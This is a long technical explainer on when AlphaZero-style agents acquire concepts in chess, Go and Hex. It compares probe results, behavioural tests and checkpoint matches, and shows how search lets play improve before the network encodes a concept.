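To compare style across whole games rather than just openings, McGrath and colleagues had four checkpoints from a single run play each other, and gave Kramnik 100 games from each pairing. He wrote his assessments before seeing the study's other results, so the probe dates can't have influenced him. But McGrath and colleagues don't report hiding from him which checkpoint was which, so he may well have known that he was looking at a weaker and a stronger version. He was also a co-author of the study.

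The checkpoint from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000. Kramnik thought the earlier version evaluated material only crudely. It misjudged complicated positions, entered exchanges that cost it pieces, and lost as a result. He thought the later version evaluated material well and exploited these mistakes.

At 64,000 steps, AlphaZero won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost one. Kramnik thought the main difference was in king safety, especially when the two sides had different kinds of pieces. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. It also undervalued sacrifices whose benefits came only much later. He added that the 64,000-step version seemed somewhat stronger in every respect.

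Kramnik again noticed a difference in king safety in the games between the 64,000-step and 128,000-step versions. He thought the later version was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. It would sometimes accept a sacrifice, defend against the attack and win with the extra material. He saw less difference in quiet positions and endgames. McGrath and colleagues report 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for the later version, which adds up to only 80 games, so at least one number is presumably a misprint.

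Kramnik's account fits the value-head weights well. Material improves first, and king safety becomes the main theme after 32,000 steps, when its weight starts to grow substantially. However, he compared only four checkpoints, each with twice as much training as the one before, so his comparison can't show whether the play changed before, during or after the change in the evaluations. A match that ends 100–0 also makes it hard to separate a concept from general strength. Lost pieces usually decide beginners' games, so a much weaker player will look bad at material whatever else it lacks.

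### Did tactics come before positional play?

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. Tactics are short sequences that win material or force checkmate, while positional play aims at small, lasting advantages. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this could be because the raw policy narrows during training. Positional advantages take many moves to show, so judging them requires a deep search. Search can't go deep while the raw policy gives every move about the same probability.

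As a rough calculation, suppose each position has 25 plausible moves. There are then 25 positions after one move and 625 after two, which uses up most of the 800 simulations. If the raw policy narrows the choice to four moves each time, the first four moves lead to only 340 positions, leaving 460 simulations for the fifth.

To test the impression, Kramnik chose ten quiet, positional openings and ten sharp, tactical ones, all of which experts consider equal for both sides. Checkpoints from 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps then played 100 games from each opening, at about one second per move:

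| Pairing | Openings | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 and 64,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The Elo gap is a little larger in the tactical openings both times. McGrath and colleagues call the difference marginal and describe it as circumstantial evidence that tactical skill might develop earlier or faster, but note that other explanations are possible.

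Draws are one such explanation. Silver and colleagues point out that frequent draws compress the Elo scale, and the positional openings produced far more of them. When only decisive games are counted, the result reverses. The 64,000-step version won 95% of those games in the tactical openings and 98% in the positional ones, and the 128,000-step version won 81% and 91%.

The test also can't distinguish learning tactics earlier from learning them faster. If AlphaZero had learned most of its tactics first, the tactical gap should be larger between the early checkpoints and smaller between the later ones. The tactical openings had the larger gap in both pairings, so these matches are only weak evidence that tactics came first.

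### AlphaGo Zero learned corner sequences and then dropped them

DeepMind published a similar timeline of play for Go before it studied concepts in chess. Go players usually begin in the corners, where standard sequences called joseki give both sides a fair result. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues recorded when joseki appeared in AlphaGo Zero's games during a three-day training run. The program used 1,600 simulations per move, so these sequences come from play with search.

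Five joseki (standard corner sequences) that professionals use appeared during AlphaGo Zero's training, and its usual corner play changed. After 10 hours, it most often played a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals play this too, but AlphaGo Zero later found a new variation and played that more often.

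The style of whole games changed as well. After 3 hours of training, both sides captured stones greedily, which Silver and colleagues compare to the play of a human beginner. After 19 hours, the games showed the basics of influence, territory and life and death (whether a group of stones can avoid capture). A game after 70 hours involved several battles at once and ended in a half-point win.

AlphaGo Zero's early focus on capturing stones resembles AlphaZero's early reliance on material, and AlphaGo Zero dropped the weak corner move much as AlphaZero dropped 2.d4. However, the Go timeline covers only behaviour. Silver and colleagues did not probe what the network represented at 3 or 19 hours, and they judged its grasp of territory from its games. The first appearance of a joseki may also mean little, since a program that plays millions of games will produce some sequences by chance. The point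 at which a sequence became the most often played is better evidence.

### Lining up the dates

The main dates from the chess study are these:

| Change | Where it shows | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Material starts to count | Value head | 2,000 (detectable) to 16,000 (clear) |
| King safety, threats and mobility start to count | Value head | After 8,000 (detectable), 32,000 (substantial) |
| Standard openings take over | Raw policy | 25,000 to 60,000 |
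| Many concepts become readable | Activations | About 32,000 |
| Piece values become conventional | Value head | 128,000 |

McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero discovers piece value first, then acquires basic opening knowledge in a short burst and refines it over hundreds of thousands of steps. The claim that piece value comes first is well supported, since material influences the evaluations by 16,000 steps and the raw policy's opening moves are still almost uniform at 25,000. But only a rough sense of material comes this early. The piece values don't reach their conventional levels until long after the standard openings are in place.

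The order is much less clear for the other concepts. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network learns about mobility between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and that this early knowledge then shapes its openings. But their weights for mobility rise substantially only from 32,000 steps, when the shift in openings is already under way. King safety and threats have the same timing. The evidence indicates that these concepts and the standard openings arrive at about the same time, but it doesn't show which comes first.

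The table also compares different parts of the agent. The raw policy learns by imitating search, so search could have been choosing 1.e4 in the training games for some time before the raw policy did. AlphaZero's actual play may therefore have changed before 25,000 steps. All of these dates would shift with different training settings.

### Should a new concept make skill jump?

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's learning progressed smoothly, judging by its Elo rating over the training run. If AlphaZero learns by acquiring concepts, one might instead expect its skill to jump each time it gets a new one. For example, a human beginner who learns to fight for the centre will place knights and pawns differently in almost every game, and should start winning more of them.

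A smooth Elo curve is good evidence against the idea that a few big discoveries produced most of the improvement, but weaker evidence against the idea that AlphaZero learns concepts at all. Because an Elo rating reflects all of a program's skills, a hundred small jumps at different times would look like a smooth curve. A concept may also become useful gradually, as the program learns when it applies.

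Some parts of AlphaZero's behaviour do change quickly. McGrath and colleagues compare the burst of opening knowledge to a sudden improvement that other researchers had found in language models' ability to pick up patterns within a text. How sudden the burst looks depends on how much training it is compared with. The 10,000 steps in which the network adopted 1.e4 are 1% of the whole run, but 40% of the training it had received by the end of them. A change in first moves is also not the same as a jump in skill, because the raw policy might learn to play 1.e4 long before it can handle the positions that follow.

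Researchers could test the objection directly by running behavioural tests for one concept on checkpoints from throughout training and comparing the scores with probe results for the same concept. McGrath and colleagues didn't do this for chess, but Lovering and colleagues did something close to it for Hex.

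## In Hex, does AlphaZero use a concept before or after its network encodes it?

Lovering and colleagues found that AlphaZero, when playing with search, began to use most Hex concepts before probes showed its network getting better at encoding them. Play with search improved on tests of these concepts about halfway through training. The raw policy and probe accuracy began to improve later. Both the test results and probe accuracy levelled off near the end.

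Lovering and colleagues paired each probe with a behavioural test for the same concept, so their result is unusually direct evidence about whether the network encodes a concept before AlphaZero uses it. However, the result depends partly on what counts as a first improvement.

### The agent and the nine concepts

Lovering and colleagues studied the strongest agent that Jones had trained on the 9×9 board. Its network has eight layers of 512 neurons, and the agent runs 64 search simulations per move, compared with the chess agent's 800. The finished agent won 92% of its games as black against MoHex. Black can always win with perfect play, so the agent was very strong but not flawless. Its training run has about 20 checkpoints (the paper's main text gives 21, the supplement 20).

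The nine concepts come from guides for human Hex players and fall into four groups:

| Group | Concepts | What they are good for |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | Connecting stones in the middle of the board |
| Edge | Edge template | Connecting a stone to an edge |
| Ladder | Bottleneck, escape | Stopping or completing a forced run along an edge |
| Negative | Dead cells, captured cells | Knowing which cells are not worth filling |

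The crescent, trapezoid and span are patterns like the bridge, but with more cells and more ways to connect. An edge template guarantees that a single stone can reach its edge. In the simplest one, the stone is one row away from the edge and has two empty cells beneath it. If the opponent fills one, the stone's owner fills the other.

In a ladder, the attacker advances along an edge and threatens to reach it with every move, so the defender has to block every time. A bottleneck lets the defender keep blocking, and the blocking stones form the defender's own chain across the board. An escape is an attacking stone already in the ladder's path. Once the ladder reaches it, the attacker has two ways to connect and the defender can block only one.

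Lovering and colleagues also separate short-term from long-term uses of a concept. A bridge is short-term if completing it wins the game, usually because chains of stones already link it to both of the player's edges. A bridge alone in the middle of the board is long-term, since it helps but doesn't yet win the game.

The researchers take understanding a concept to mean both recognising it, which the probes test, and exploiting it in play, which the behavioural tests check.

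### Probing for a bridge

A black bridge has two empty cells, A and B, between its two stones. If white plays one, black joins the stones by playing the other.

To make boards for the probes, Lovering and colleagues placed this pattern at different points on an empty board and added white stones at random. They also made boards without a bridge by moving the two bridge stones to random cells. This kept the mix of stones the same, so a probe couldn't succeed just by counting them. For the short-term version, they added stones that linked the bridge to black's edges. They generated 2,500 boards for each concept.

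They fitted a separate linear probe for each layer of the network and for the raw board, using roughly 2,000 of the boards for training and 500 for testing. The task is simpler than most in the chess study because each probe only has to output yes or no.

As a control, Lovering and colleagues fitted a second set of probes to scrambled boards. They moved the cells of every board by the same fixed rule, so a scrambled bridge still forms a consistent pattern, but its cells no longer touch and the pattern means nothing in Hex. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on scrambled ones, so accuracies of 95% and 70% would give a selectivity of 25 points.

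This control addresses two of the ways in which a probe's results can be misleading. A linear probe on the raw board should do equally well on real and scrambled boards, since it can attach each weight to the cell's new position. So should a probe on an untrained network of this kind, because every cell feeds into every first-layer neuron through a random weight, and scrambling the cells therefore makes no difference on average. Selectivity should be close to zero in both cases, so a clearly positive value is evidence that training has adapted the network to real Hex boards.

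By the end of training, selectivity was high for most of the short-term concepts and slightly lower for the long-term ones. Probes detected long-term concepts best in the middle layers and short-term concepts best in the final ones. Lovering and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for this but don't test them. Short-term concepts may need information from the whole board, which takes more layers to combine, or they may be closer to the output because they feed directly into the choice of move.

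They see a similar pattern in the chess plots, where readability peaks in later blocks for check than for material imbalance. The comparison is informal because the chess study didn't sort its concepts into short-term and long-term.

### Forcing the agent to use a bridge

To test behaviour on the bridge, Lovering and colleagues place the same pattern of two black stones and two empty cells on the board and connect the black stones to black's edges. They then run white stones from white's edges right up to the bridge, so that whoever wins the contest for A and B wins the game. Finally, they add the fewest random stones needed to make the position legal.

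White now plays A. If black replies with B, black wins and passes the test. If black plays anywhere else, white takes B, completes its own chain and wins. Each concept has 100 such positions, and the pass rate is the share in which the agent, with or without search, plays the expected moves.

The tests have to force AlphaZero to use a concept, because its training rewards a win in twenty moves as much as a win in two. In one endgame from the agent's own games, black's three bridges together guaranteed a win, and every move open to black had an estimated value above 0.98. Lovering and colleagues continued the game 100 times, and 49 of those times the agent took more moves than it needed. AlphaZero may therefore ignore a bridge simply because it can still win later.

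To check how much the forcing matters, the researchers also ran the tests on boards where white's stones did not reach white's edges, so a slow reply didn't lose. Pass rates were lower, which they attribute to the agent taking slower routes to victory rather than failing to see that the expected move wins.

The dead-cell and captured-cell tests work differently, because there the agent passes by leaving the cells alone as it plays on against itself.

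Lovering and colleagues point out that in all of the forced tests the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so an agent with only a general habit of interrupting such chains might pass many of them without any specific knowledge of bridges or crescents. They reply that the pass rates vary between concepts, though they admit the differences are small, and that the agent still has to use the concept to interrupt the chain. The first reply is weak, since a general blocking habit could also work better on some shapes than on others.

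In the bridge test, the right reply completes black's chain and wins immediately, so an agent could find it by looking for a winning move, without already knowing that A and B were interchangeable. Human players value a bridge mainly because they can leave it alone until the opponent attacks it. A test of that would check whether the agent plays elsewhere before any attack instead of wasting a move on the connection. The published test shows only that the agent can complete a bridge when the game depends on it.

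### What improved first

These are the changes that Lovering and colleagues report, in order as far as their descriptions allow:

| Change | When |
|---|---|
| Search rates the correct move well above average more often | Before the tests are passed |
| Agent with search starts to pass the tests | About halfway |
| Raw policy starts to pass the tests | After the agent with search |
| First layer starts to reflect which cells are neighbours | About halfway, after the first gains in play |
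| Probe accuracy starts to rise | After the first gains in play |
| Test results and probe accuracy level off | Near the end |

The paper establishes that the last two onsets and the raw policy's onset all come after the first gains in play with search, but the published dates don't put these three onsets in a strict order.

Lovering and colleagues consider it unsurprising, but not inevitable, that search improved before the raw policy did. They conclude that search finds the concepts, especially internal ones such as the bridge, and that the network learns them as it is trained to imitate the search.

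"Halfway" most likely means half of the checkpoints, not half of the training computation. The time axis in their plots begins at 5%, which is one checkpoint out of 20, and Jones saved the checkpoints on an exponential schedule. If each one had received 1.5 times as much computation as the one before, the tenth would have used less than 2% of the total. The true ratio may be different, but the agent had probably done much less than half of its training computation when it began to pass the tests.

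### Early signs before the first passes

The agent's search began to favour the correct moves before it favoured them enough to play them. Lovering and colleagues measured this with a z-score, which expresses how far the score of the correct move is from the average of all the moves:

z = (score of the correct move − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the scores in a position have an average of −8 and a standard deviation of 2. If the correct move scores −5, its z-score is 1.5, so it stands out from most of the others. But if another move scores −4, the agent will tend to play that one and fail the test.

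The share of positions in which the correct move had a z-score above 1 started to rise before the pass rate did. The agent began to play the bridge reliably around 60% of the way along the time axis. Lovering and colleagues call the information it has before then "pre-conceptual".

This is partly expected from how the two measures work. A move normally has to become one of the highest-scoring moves before it becomes the first choice. Also, if the scores followed a bell curve but were unrelated to the position, about one move in six would still have a z-score above 1. The z-score measure therefore starts higher than the pass rate and can detect much smaller changes.

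The early rise is still informative because the search procedure doesn't change during training. The agent runs 64 simulations at both the first and last checkpoints. Only the network that guides them changes, so any improvement in play with search must come from something the network has learned, even if a probe for the concept can't detect it. Lovering and colleagues summarise their finding by saying that search discovers concepts before the network learns to encode them. This is fair if "encode" means that a linear probe can read the concept more accurately than at the start, but the network must already have learned something relevant when play first improved.

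### Did the network learn the board first?

The network's design contains no information about which cells touch each other. Each cell is a separate input, as if the board were a list, so the network has to learn this from games. One might expect it to do so before it learns about bridges, since the definition of a bridge depends on which cells are neighbours.

To test this, Lovering and colleagues looked at the first layer's weights, which include a list of numbers for each cell. They compared two cells by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This sum, the dot product, is large when the network treats the two cells alike. For every cell, they ranked the other cells by dot product and compared the ranking with the true distances on the board.

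The ranking first improved about halfway through training, after the agent with search had started to do better on the behavioural tests. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the closest cells in the ranking were nearly all true neighbours. Lovering and colleagues therefore found no sign that the agent learns the layout of the board before it learns concepts. An agent with search can win a fight over a bridge without knowledge of the layout in its first layer, since the rules built into the program determine which chains win.

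This finding is less secure than the one about search and the raw policy. The ranking doesn't cover later layers, where the network could combine information about neighbouring cells, and it uses only the weights for one player's stones. Lovering and colleagues plot the ranking's quality on a scale that runs only from about 0.92 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. If they dated its first improvement by the 5% rule they used for the other measures, the score had to rise through most of that range before any improvement counted.

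The neighbour ranking and the probes improved at similar times, which Lovering and colleagues take to suggest that concepts of different complexity develop in parallel, without an obvious curriculum. In chess, by contrast, material influenced the evaluations before king safety did. The Hex concepts may only appear to develop together because the later checkpoints are widely spaced. If the network learned about neighbours shortly before it learned about bridges, both could first appear in the same checkpoint.

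### Why the ladder concepts are an exception

The bottleneck and the escape don't fit the usual order, because probes can detect them easily. Lovering and colleagues suggest this is because ladders run along the edges of the board, where fewer arrangements are possible. A probe may be able to learn most of these arrangements one by one, and it can do the same on scrambled boards, so selectivity is low.

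For these two concepts, high accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned, and it would be a mistake to count them as cases in which the network encoded a concept before the agent used it. Dating an onset by a rise in accuracy also has limits. If a probe for the escape had an accuracy of 96% at the first checkpoint, its accuracy could never rise by five percentage points, however much the network later learned about ladders.

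### How the threshold affects the order

Lovering and colleagues consider a measure to have first improved when it shows a 5% increase over its baseline. They use the same threshold for pass rates and probe accuracy, although pass rates have much further to rise.

Here are some invented results for one concept at five neighbouring checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
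| Tests passed with search (%) | 0 | 8 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Probe accuracy (%) | 80 | 82 | 86 | 93 | 96 |

If an onset requires a rise of five percentage points, the pass rate meets that threshold at checkpoint 10, when it reaches 8%. The probe first reaches the required 85% at checkpoint 11, so the onset in play comes before the onset in the probe.

If an onset instead requires half of the final rise, both onsets fall at checkpoint 12. The pass rate rises by 100 points in total and passes 50% at that checkpoint. The probe rises by 16 points in total, so its threshold is 88%, which it reaches at the same checkpoint.

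If the threshold is a tenth of the final rise, the order reverses. The probe reaches its threshold of 81.6% at checkpoint 10, and the pass rate reaches its threshold of 10% at checkpoint 11. Depending on the threshold, the same curves can put either measure first or show a tie.

The reason is that five points are only 5% of the total rise in the pass rate but 31% of the total rise in probe accuracy, so a fixed threshold requires the probe to complete much more of its rise. The real curves have a similar imbalance. Lovering and colleagues plot pass rates from 0 to 100% but probe accuracy from 60% to 100%. Even if a probe's accuracy rose across that whole range, five points would be an eighth of its rise.

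A 5% increase could also mean 5% of the starting value rather than five percentage points. That reading would favour play even more, because a probe that starts at 80% would need to gain four points, while a pass rate that starts at zero would count as improved after a single pass.

Requiring a minimum rise helps rule out chance, though. With 500 test boards, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a two-point rise could easily be chance, while a five-point rise is much less likely to be. In the example, the tenth-of-the-rise rule puts the probe first because of a two-point gain, which is too small to trust without more test boards.

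The threshold therefore doesn't refute the published order, but it means the gap between play and probes could be partly or wholly an effect of the measurement. Both measures level off at around the same time, which may be because the network really catches up with the search or because the two were rising together all along. Lovering and colleagues published their code and results, so other researchers could work out the order again under different rules.

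This problem doesn't arise when comparing the agent with search to the raw policy, because both face the same positions and are scored from 0 to 100%. If the agent with search starts to pass at an earlier checkpoint than the raw policy, a difference in scale can't explain the gap.

The probes and the tests also use different boards. The forced tests cover the short-term version of a concept, in which the pattern already connects to the edges. The probe onset is averaged over the short-term and long-term versions where both exist. If the long-term version became readable later, it would make the average onset later and widen the apparent gap. The fairest comparison would be between the forced tests and the short-term probes alone.

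### Would another training run give the same order?

We can't use the error bars on the onset plots to answer this question, because they all come from the same trained agent. According to Lovering and colleagues, the bars show the standard deviation across random seeds, which fix the random choices in an experiment, and across the short-term and long-term versions of the concepts. They used three seeds each for encoding the boards, fitting the probes and running the behavioural tests.

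The error bars therefore show how much the dates change when the measurements are repeated on one agent, and how much they differ between two versions of a concept. They don't include variation between training runs, which can be large. In chess, for example, AlphaZero's training runs ended with opposite preferences in the Ruy Lopez.

Lovering and colleagues come closer to a replication with three more of Jones's agents:

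| Agent | Layers | Neurons per layer | Wins as black against MoHex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 8 | 512 | 92% |
| Narrower | 8 | 256 | 77% |
| Shallower | 4 | 512 | 92% |
| Shallowest | 2 | 1,024 | 92% |

Each of these networks had its own training run. Lovering and colleagues plotted the onsets for all of them and present the results as a replication of the main figures. In every agent, search and the raw policy passed the tests more often as training went on. The two-layer and four-layer networks also showed the same division, with short-term concepts in the last layers and long-term concepts in the middle.

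This makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to one network. But each of the four designs was trained only once, so the results can't show how much the order would vary between networks of the same design. The supplement also gives no numerical dates for the onsets and no test of whether the gap between play and probes is consistent.

Further replication would take little compute. The analysis took about 24 hours on a GPU for all four agents, and about eight for the main one. A replication would only require training several copies of the main agent from different random starting weights and running the published tests on their checkpoints.

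### Why the chess study saw no such gap

McGrath and colleagues found that many chess concepts became readable at around the time the opening moves changed. They also report that the concepts started to influence the value head at about the point when probes could read them. Neither result contradicts the Hex study, because the two studies compared different things:

| | Chess | Hex |
|---|---|---|
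| Main measure of behaviour | Raw policy's opening moves | Replies in forced positions |
| Search in that measure | None | 64 simulations per move |
| Link to a single concept | Loose | Close |
| Boards for the probes | Positions from human games | Computer-generated boards |
| Reported order | Roughly together | Play with search first |

The most important difference is search. In chess, the raw policy, the value head and the probes all depend on the activations from a single pass through the network, so it is not surprising that they change at similar times. An agent with search combines the results of many passes, so it can act well on a position before any one pass produces the right move.

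The findings fit a timeline in which play with search improves first, then the raw policy improves and the concept becomes readable to probes, at roughly the same time. The Hex study supports the first part and the chess study is consistent with the second, but neither tested the whole sequence. Lovering and colleagues report that the raw policy improves after the search, but their plot of the onsets gives only one date for behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the raw policy improved before or after the probes did. For chess, there is no record of how the checkpoints played with search on positions built around one concept. Kramnik's games involved search but weren't built around one concept.

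The result also depends on how closely the behavioural measure matches the concept. Lovering and colleagues also compared probe accuracy with the Hex agent's overall Elo rating and found that the two improved together. So even in Hex, and with search, play does not clearly improve before probe accuracy when it is measured by general strength. A preference for 1.e4 over 1.f3 probably also depends on many skills, so the chess study might have found a gap with narrower tests.

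The chess and Hex results may differ less in timing than they appear to. Many chess concepts became readable after about 3% of the training steps, while the Hex agent improved about halfway along its time axis. But that axis probably counts checkpoints, in which case halfway could also be a few per cent of the training computation or less. Both agents would then have picked up the basic concepts early and spent most of their training refining them.

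Leela's public checkpoints would allow a direct comparison in chess. For example, researchers could test each checkpoint, with and without search, on positions where only one move saves an attacked queen. They could also probe each checkpoint's network for the same threat, then compare when play with search, play without search and probe accuracy each reach the same fraction of their total improvement. If chess follows the same order as Hex, play with search should improve first.

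## Why can search use a concept that the network has not yet learned?

Search can find a good move by following the replies to it, even if the network rates that move poorly. Training then makes the network more likely to choose the moves that search chose. This would explain why the Hex agent of Lovering and colleagues passed tests with search before its raw policy passed them alone. But the network can also learn a pattern from game results first and then guide search to it.

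### How search decides which moves to try

At every position in a simulation, AlphaZero follows the move with the highest score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the formula, which in simplified notation is

score = Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value, from −1 to +1, of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the probability that the raw policy gives the move. N is the number of earlier simulations that tried any move from this position, and n is the number that tried this move. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has tried less often.

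The second term is largest for moves with a high P and few tries, and it shrinks as n grows. The raw policy therefore mainly influences which moves the search tries first, while Q mainly influences where most of the simulations go. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, argue that this makes the value head much more important to AlphaZero's play than the raw policy. They say that replacing the value head with a random function would make the agent's moves almost random, whereas giving every move the same P would only somewhat weaken the agent.

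The values behind Q come from two sources. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the result. Otherwise, the value head estimates it. That estimate can be useful even if the network lacks the relevant concept. Suppose an opponent's knight attacks the agent's queen, and the network has learned to count material but not to detect threats. The search tries a move that ignores the knight, then the capture, and reaches a position with the queen gone. The value head rates that position as nearly lost, which lowers the Q of the move that ignored the knight. The agent therefore saves its queen by combining the rules with a simpler concept, the material count.

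### A worked example

Take an idealised position with three legal moves, of which the first two lose and the third draws. The raw policy has this badly wrong and gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Assume the search gets the true values straight away, so that Q is −1 for the losing moves and 0 for the third. With c = 1.25 and 64 simulations, c·√N is 10, and the scores at the end of the search are

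first move: −1 + 7/(1 + n₁)

second move: −1 + 2.5/(1 + n₂)

third move: 0 + 0.5/(1 + n₃)

Each simulation goes to the move with the highest score, and each visit lowers that move's score. After 64 simulations, the three moves have 6, 2 and 56 visits. The agent plays the most visited move, the third, although the raw policy still prefers the first by 14 to 1.

The position then enters the training data, with the share of visits each move received as its target. Silver and colleagues train the network to minimise

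loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's final result and v is the value head's prediction of it, so the first term penalises bad predictions. The list π contains the search's visit shares, and p contains the raw policy's probabilities. The product π·log p is the sum of each visit share times the logarithm of the matching probability. The last term penalises large weights, where θ stands for all the weights in the network, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant unrelated to the c in the search formula.

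In the example, the middle term is 2.71 at first and would fall to its minimum of 0.42 if the raw policy matched the visit shares exactly. The network computes each probability from a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The slope of the loss with respect to a move's logit is simply p − π:

| Move | Raw probability (p) | Q | Visits | Target (π) | p − π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
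| First | 0.70 | −1 | 6 | 0.09 | +0.61 |
| Second | 0.25 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.02 | +0.23 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0 | 56.5 | 0.88 | −0.83 |

Training moves each logit against its slope, so it pushes the third move's logit up strongly and the other two down. But if one update changed each logit by a fifth of its slope, the third move's probability would rise only from 0.05 to 0.064, and the first move's would still be 0.68. It would take about a dozen such updates before the raw policy gave the third move the highest probability. Until then, the agent would play correctly with search and wrongly without it. This count doesn't show how many real training steps the change would take, because a real update averages over thousands of positions and changes weights that all of them share.

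DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as a program that "becomes its own teacher". A single training target like the one above covers one position, and the network could learn it as an isolated case. But if thousands of positions contain a bridge and search keeps choosing the reply that completes it, a general representation of bridges becomes an efficient way to match all those targets.

The example made the search easier by assuming that the third move's value was available from the start. In practice, a program has to give untried moves a provisional value. If it treats them as losses, the third move looks no better than the others until the search first tries it, and the move's low P delays that first try. The other moves get 17 simulations before the third gets any. The third still ends up with 47 of the 64 visits, so the agent plays it. With a P of 0.01, however, the search would need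 about 97 simulations before trying the move, so a search of 64 would miss it.

Search can therefore be ahead of the raw policy, though sometimes only to a limited extent. McGrath and colleagues mixed random noise into the raw policy's probabilities during training, which makes search more likely to try moves that the policy rates as improbable. With 800 simulations per move, their search would also find moves that the Hex agent's search, with 64, might never examine.

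### How far ahead does search stay?

Search makes a very large difference over whole games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 for the raw network. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates that only eight simulations per move add about 325 points to the strength of the KataGo network it examined. Strength rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of simulations, and by similar amounts for weak and strong networks, so a strong network can still learn from search.

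Search's advantage over the raw network doesn't depend on the details of AlphaZero's formula either. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) compared several networks with and without search, using four search methods, some of which don't build a tree, with 800 iterations per move. Every method clearly beat the raw network, and most of the differences between methods were smaller than the gap between search and no search.

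A large gap in overall strength between playing with and without search doesn't imply a large gap for every concept. Once the raw policy answers every attack on a bridge correctly, search can't improve on those answers, even if it still adds 2,000 points across whole games.

### The value head could learn the pattern first

The loss also trains the network on z, the result of the game, so the network can learn without relying on the search's visit shares. If players with more bridges tend to win, the value head can learn to rate positions with bridges highly, whatever moves the search currently favours.

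Suppose that, in the three-move example, the end of the game is now too far away for the search to reach, and the value head gives −0.5 to every position, whichever move is played first. Q is then the same for all three moves, so the visits follow the raw policy, at about 46, 16 and 2. The agent plays the losing first move, and training on the targets of 0.72, 0.25 and 0.04 barely changes the raw policy.

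If the value head then learns from game results to give −0.2 to the positions after the third move, the visits change to about 21, 7 and 36. The agent plays the third move, and the raw policy's training target for that move is 0.56. The change in play comes from a modest improvement in the value head, and search only transfers what the value head learned to the choice of move and the policy target.

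In both accounts the raw policy improves last, so both are consistent with the finding that the Hex agent improved with search before it improved without it. The late rise in probe accuracy favours the account in which search leads, but not decisively. Lovering and colleagues probed the network's layers but not the value head's output, which might have begun to favour the right positions before a linear probe could detect any change.

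The forced tests for bridges are unusually easy for search, because the rules alone determine the value of the winning reply. A bridge in the middle of an open board is harder for search to evaluate, since its benefit may come twenty moves later. Search could plausibly use the short-term version of a concept before the value head learns it, while the value head learns the long-term version first.

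The two influences can also alternate. The value head might first learn from game results to recognise a lost queen. Search could then find moves that avoid losing the queen, and the raw policy could learn those moves. As play improved, the value head could learn about subtler threats from the new games.

### What data would tell the two apart?

Researchers would need to record the value head's output on the behavioural tests at every checkpoint, alongside the moves chosen with and without search. They should use positions in which the correct move doesn't end the game immediately, so that the value head has a position to evaluate after the move. If the value head rates that position above the alternatives before the agent with search starts to pass the tests, it probably guided search to the correct move. If the agent passes while the value head still ranks those positions wrongly, search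 must be finding the correct move by looking further ahead.

Varying the number of simulations would also help show whether the network has learned the pattern. If its value head has learned it, the agent can pick out the right move by looking one move ahead, so a small search should be enough. If the agent finds the right move only when the search is large enough to reach the end of the game or a decisive capture, it is relying mostly on looking ahead.

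A third experiment would combine two checkpoints in one search, taking the raw policy from one and the value head from the other. Suppose checkpoint 8 fails the bridge tests and checkpoint 12 passes them. If checkpoint 8 passes with checkpoint 12's value head, but not with checkpoint 12's raw policy, then it failed because its own evaluation wasn't good enough. The two outputs share most of their layers, so the experiment has to run both networks in full and take one output from each. Researchers could run all three experiments on Jones's public Hex agents.

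### Why training settings change the dates

The training targets that search produces are limited by the network it uses. In the chess runs, the network that played the games changed every 1,000 training steps. Between changes, the network in training drew about four million positions from a buffer of one million, and every target came from searches with older networks. An improvement at step 10,200 couldn't affect the games until step 11,000, and the new games then took time to replace the old ones in the buffer.

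By 32,000 steps, when many chess concepts became readable, the self-play network had changed only about 32 times. If the network has to learn about material before it can learn about threats from search, each stage needs at least one of these changes and probably several. A longer interval between changes would probably delay the concepts that depend on earlier ones, though perhaps not in proportion, because the network would also train for longer in each interval. McGrath and colleagues report results for only one interval, so the size of the effect is unknown.

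The choice of training positions also matters. For the first 30 half-moves of each game, McGrath and colleagues' agent picked moves at random, favouring those its search had visited more often. After that, it always played the most visited move. Training used at most about 30 positions per game on average, because neighbouring positions are so similar. In 80% of games, a side resigned once the value head estimated its expected score at 5% or less. Only the remaining 20% contained examples of finishing off a hopeless opponent, so concepts that matter mainly in won endings had fewer chances to develop.

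In *Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Daliri (2022) directly tested whether training on different positions speeds up learning. Daliri argues that self-play soon narrows to the moves that search rates highly, which leaves the agent unprepared for other moves. On each of two board sizes, Daliri trained one ordinary agent and four agents with forced openings. The forced openings were one, two or three moves long, or a mixture of these lengths, and were drawn at random from a database for every training game. All other settings were the same.

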